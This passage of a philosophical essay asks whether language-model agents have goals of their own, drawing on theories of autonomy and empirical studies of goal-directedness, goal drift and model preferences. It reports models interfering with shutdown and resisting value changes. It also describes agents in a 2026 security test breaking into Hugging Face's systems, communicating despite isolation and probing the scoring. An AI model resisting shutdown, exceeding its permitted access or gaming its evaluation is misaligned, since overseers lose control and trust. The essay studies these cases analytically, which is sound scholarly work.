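The claim that a model's activity does not affect it is true of a finished model in use but not of a model in training. In one method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the better attempts more likely in future, so what the model does changes what it later becomes. This is still far from individuality in their sense, because the changes do not help to produce or maintain the machinery the model runs on. A company may keep a model because it works well, but that does not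 make the model an individual, since people keep ordinary tools for the same reason.

Engineers have tried to turn language models into agents by adding memory, planning, self-criticism, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an unaided model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. The comparison suggests that memory is not the main thing a model lacks, since Leonard acts even though he keeps his memories on paper. If a model with an equally good notebook does not act, the reason must be that the notebook serves no purpose of the model's own.

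Barandiaran and Almendros's case therefore depends mainly on the condition about norms. A defender of artificial agents can point out that children also learn norms from other people. In one training method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained to give answers like the rewritten ones. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that a child, unlike the model, has a body with needs and so has some norms before being taught any. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that self-maintenance gives a system norms.

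Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that other philosophical starting points lead to different conclusions. On one traditional view, a mind is essentially something that draws inferences from representations of the world, as a person does when they read that it will rain and take an umbrella. Language models can draw such inferences, so on that view it is hard to deny that they are agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks" and think it can change human action without acting itself. They introduce the term "midtended" agency for cases where a person and a model together produce something close to an intention. For example, a writer who does not yet know how a letter should end may accept a suggested sentence and recognise it as what they wanted to say. The model here helps to form the intention, whereas a hammer helps someone carry out an intention they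 already have.

### A threshold that does not require life

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* proposes a test for agency that does not require life or consciousness. Under this test, something is an agent if some of what it does is up to it. It is up to a cat, for example, whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. Three things must always influence an agent's goals and actions: what it has learned and done as an individual, what it is able to do, and its surroundings. Its goals and actions must in turn change these.

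By this test, the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. But the paper suggests that someone might make one by giving a model both a lasting record of its experiences and modules for planning and carrying out scientific experiments. The paper also denies that single-celled organisms act in the required sense, because their responses to stimuli such as light seem to depend on their species and not on what they have learned as individuals. Barandiaran and his colleagues reach nearly the opposite verdicts, since they consider the bacterium an agent but not the language model. The two sides disagree about whether agency requires having needs or learning from one's own past, and facts about how the systems work cannot settle this.

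Ferreira classifies most current systems as reactive, because a request, a schedule or some other event sets them going. A more proactive agent would decide for itself whether a situation called for action. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds revocable authority over what it does on their behalf, even if its goals came from outside. This definition is useful for deciding who is responsible for a system, but it does not show whose goals the system is pursuing. A program that writes code for a developer would apparently become autonomous as soon as the developer's authorisation lapsed, without any change in how it worked.

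### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers have tried to build machines that come closer to what the critics ask for. In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated a wheeled robot that steered towards lights. He was inspired by Ashby's homeostat and by people who gradually adapt to goggles that invert what they see. The connections of each artificial nerve cell in the robot's controller began to change if the cell's activity left a set range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select controllers that both approached lights and kept their cells within range. He then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robot at first turned away from lights, but its connections could keep changing until it approached them again, even though he had not selected the controllers for coping with swapped sensors.

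The equation for negative feedback, e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t), shows how this can work. Let e be the angle between the robot's heading and the light, and let k be ½ while the sensors are the right way round. Swapping them changes k to −½, so an angle of 8 degrees grows to 12, 18 and then 27. Suppose a cell leaves its range when the angle exceeds 20 degrees, and this reverses the connection and changes k back to ½. The angle then falls from 27 to 13.5 and keeps shrinking.

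The robot recovers because its cells stay within their range when it approaches lights. Selection created that link and could have created the opposite one. If the cells left their range whenever the robot faced a light, the robot would learn to avoid lights under the same rule, and its cells would be just as stable. The robot adapts in a way that resembles an organism, but it does not need to adapt in order to exist, because it keeps running whether or not its cells stay within range.

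In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist whose work on brain damage Ellis cites, proposed giving robots vulnerable bodies. Soft materials full of sensors would let a robot detect threats to its body and behave in ways that kept it within safe limits. They hoped that such machines might develop something like feelings, which would guide their behaviour. Their proposal addresses the complaint that nothing is at stake for a machine more directly than Di Paolo's robot does.

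Vulnerability alone is not enough, since a wine glass is vulnerable too. The danger must be to the machine itself and must affect what it does, as it would if a robot whose circuits were overheating moved into the shade. An engineer could write a program that lowers a number called "health" and switches the robot off at zero, but the robot would stop only because of that instruction, whereas melted circuits would stop it without one. A critic may object that an engineer could replace the melted circuits, but a patient with a failing heart has something to lose even if a surgeon can replace it.

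There would therefore be as much reason to think that the robot in the shade has needs as that a bacterium does, unless only a system that makes its own parts can have needs. Jaeger thinks only such a system can. He says a machine would have to build its own hardware according to its own goals, using materials far more adaptable than any now available and a kind of computing that does not separate software from hardware. He regards chips modelled on nerve cells as a tiny first step and expects a true artificial agent, if anyone ever makes one, to come from a biological laboratory. His objection would not apply to such a machine, even though people had designed the first one. Ellis could still deny that it acted, on the grounds that it felt nothing, and there is no agreed way to find out whether it felt anything.

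## What current AI agents do

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which usually stay fixed after training. At each call, the program gives the model a text, called the context, which contains its instructions, the user's request and a record of the run so far. The model calculates how likely each possible next token, a word or part of one, is to follow. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If the reply contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Since the weights do not change, anything the agent learns during a run has to be in the context or in files it has written.

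It is hard to say which part of an AI agent would be the individual that acts. A company can use one set of weights for thousands of tasks at once. If the weights were the individual, it would be drafting one customer's contract while fixing another's software, with no connection between the two. A single model call is too brief, since it ends before the tool it requests has run. The most plausible candidate is the whole run, because its later steps depend on its earlier ones and all of them serve one task. But an engineer can copy the context halfway through and continue it twice, or continue it with a different model. In Ellis's terms, the run is a pattern and the model is the substratum that currently carries it. Unlike a cell, which makes its own substratum, the run uses one that the engineer chooses.

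### How much effort a model puts into its task

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that is not very well.

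In one of their tasks, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings varied at random, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block that is 1 centimetre, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to a quarter of a centimetre. To estimate R*, the researchers first had the model only measure a block, and recorded its errors. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, that careful measuring would give 17.4 (R*), and that the model's towers average 16.8. Its score is then 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

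Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead with a poor design. Urging a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

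Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a low score could mean that another tendency was competing with the task, much as an animal balances finding food against saving energy. A high score does not show that the goal is the model's own, since a torpedo that made full use of its steering would also score 1.

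*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it tries to reach a goal square on grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This looks more like a habit of fetching keys than like choosing a means to an end.

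Arghal and colleagues could also recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted it. This is better evidence that the model represents a goal than success alone, but the researchers had put the goal in the prompt.

### Whether a goal lasts through a long run

If an agent has a goal of its own, it should presumably keep pursuing it when circumstances favour a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite goal without ordering it to change. They measured goal drift by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure.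 For example, if it put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

All four models, versions of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the goal, they scored from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt also called it the agent's "one and only goal".

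The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, some of them more than 90,000 tokens long, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. The models were generally worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

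The growing distance between the instructions and the agent's latest step probably did not cause the drift, because filler text of the same length had much less effect. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Arike and colleagues propose that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

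If they are right, a drifting run resembles Egbert and Barandiaran's self-sustaining habits. Each purchase of profitable shares adds an example to the context, which makes the next such purchase more likely. A theorist who thinks habits supply their own norms could count each purchase as a success for the habit, like the smoker's cigarette. But it seems more natural to say that the agent is losing its goal, which suggests that a pattern does not become a goal just by persisting.

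Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift in 30 rounds. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Some, such as Qwen3-235B, continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

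Every model that took over received the same instructions and history, but some continued the earlier behaviour and others corrected it. The goal that a run pursues therefore depends on both the context and the weights, so neither by itself is a good candidate for the agent that is acting. In another test, the researchers rewrote the instructions after 15 rounds to reverse the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, but only because their own records preserved it. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually switched to the new goal.

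Training also gives models tendencies that compete with their instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. They put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini initially complied, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the arguments were for efficiency, it hardly drifted from the rule.

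This asymmetry is some of the best evidence that a model can bring a standing preference to its task. It is not conclusive, because a warning about a security hole may be a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about slow code. The preference also differs between models, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

Drift remains a practical problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a failure of agents on long tasks and proposes training a second agent to watch the first and steer it back. Ellis and Newton would say that the second agent then regulates the first from outside. But if the two agents count as one system, the regulation is internal, so whether the objection holds again depends on what counts as the individual.

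### Preferences that may not motivate anything

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a stronger claim, that language models have already developed value systems of their own. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that

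P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce such a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing, and nobody seems to have intended them. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

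The choices are too consistent to be random. But a ranking can be consistent without being a goal. For example, a chess program's table of piece values is consistent, but it does nothing until another part of the program uses it. Mazeika and colleagues try to address this by showing that the largest models picked their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, but those questions only asked the models what they would choose.

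Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. They first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

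Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better, because directly urging them to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work won only about 40% of comparisons with unsponsored work when success would fund something harmful.

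So the rankings did not motivate the models here, although avoiding harm may have. A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could say that a conscientious writer also does equally good work whether or not they like the cause. That is a fair point about a single essay, but it still means that the value systems have little visible influence on what the models do.

Other critics question the measurements. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether surveys of models' cultural values reveal anything about the models or only reflect the survey's design, and found significant limitations in such surveys. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to put numbers on a person's preferences. If the numbers were consistent, a person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another would pay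 $10 to exchange the second for the first. No single set of values could reproduce the models' answers. These judgements concerned somebody else's preferences, so they do not refute the claim about the models' own, but they suggest that consistency in one kind of question may not carry over to another.

### Resisting shutdown

An agent that tried to stay switched on for its own sake would come closer to what theorists of autonomy look for. In 2025 Palisade Research reported apparent cases of this. It had models solve simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on, despite instructions to allow it.

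Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, re-examined the experiment. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was mainly about completing the task. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering with it.

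This is strong evidence that those models were not protecting themselves for their own sake, because a drive to survive should not disappear when an instruction becomes clearer. Menon and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Some of GPT-5 mini's apparent drift went away once the prompt stated that shares the fund already held counted as part of the budget. But ambiguity may not explain every case, because Palisade Research later reported that several newer models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to.

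Even those cases could be excessive persistence at a task rather than self-preservation. Researchers could test this better by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, or by promising that another agent would finish the work. A model that still interfered with the shutdown would be protecting something other than the task.

The evidence about models protecting their values is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed, but added that this does not show active resistance. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to, and think this raises the possibility of goals that do not come from the prompt. Such goals could still come from training, but that alone would not prevent them from being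 the system's own.

### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their computer-security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents had been trying to do. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

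These agents were clearly doing more than giving fixed responses to a prompt. They kept up a joint effort that nobody had asked for, which is hard to describe without mentioning an aim. The aim is easier to explain, because training rewards models for scoring well and knowing how the scoring works can help with that. To apply Kenton and colleagues' test, an investigator would also need to find out whether the agents would have lost interest in the scoring if understanding it could no longer affect their results. If so, understanding the scoring was a means to a higher score. The group is also a candidate for the individual that acts, since the effort may have belonged to it more than to any single run.

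### Four systems compared

A language-model agent controls some of its own background conditions. It can write notes, install software and try another tool when one fails, but it does not normally alter its weights or keep its computer running. A request usually starts a run, as Ferreira points out, though the agent may then choose hundreds of steps without further help. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* classes even automated laboratories that design their own experiments as merely self-driven, because people still prescribe what the laboratories do. During a long run, an agent gains some of the individual history that the paper's test requires, but it usually loses that history when the run ends.

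The table compares such an agent with three systems from the earlier argument. "Disputed" marks entries where the theories imply different answers even given the same facts.

| System | Control over its background conditions | Self-maintenance | Source of its activity | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Disputed: the room's temperature triggers each switch, but the answer may depend on where an observer draws the boundary | The householder's |
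| Homeostat | Yes, over the settings of its connections | No, it continues to exist whether or not it becomes stable | Disputed: it changes its own settings, but only after a disturbance | Disputed: Ashby chose the limit, but the machine adapts to stay within it |
| Language-model agent | Partly, over its context, files and tools | No, people maintain its weights and hardware | Disputed: a request starts the run, but the agent selects most of the steps | Disputed: its goals come from prompts and training, and may or may not become its own |
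| Bacterium | Yes, including the production of its own parts | Yes | Disputed: its metabolism powers and influences its swimming, but a sceptic sees a reaction to sugar | Disputed: survival, if self-maintenance can supply a norm |
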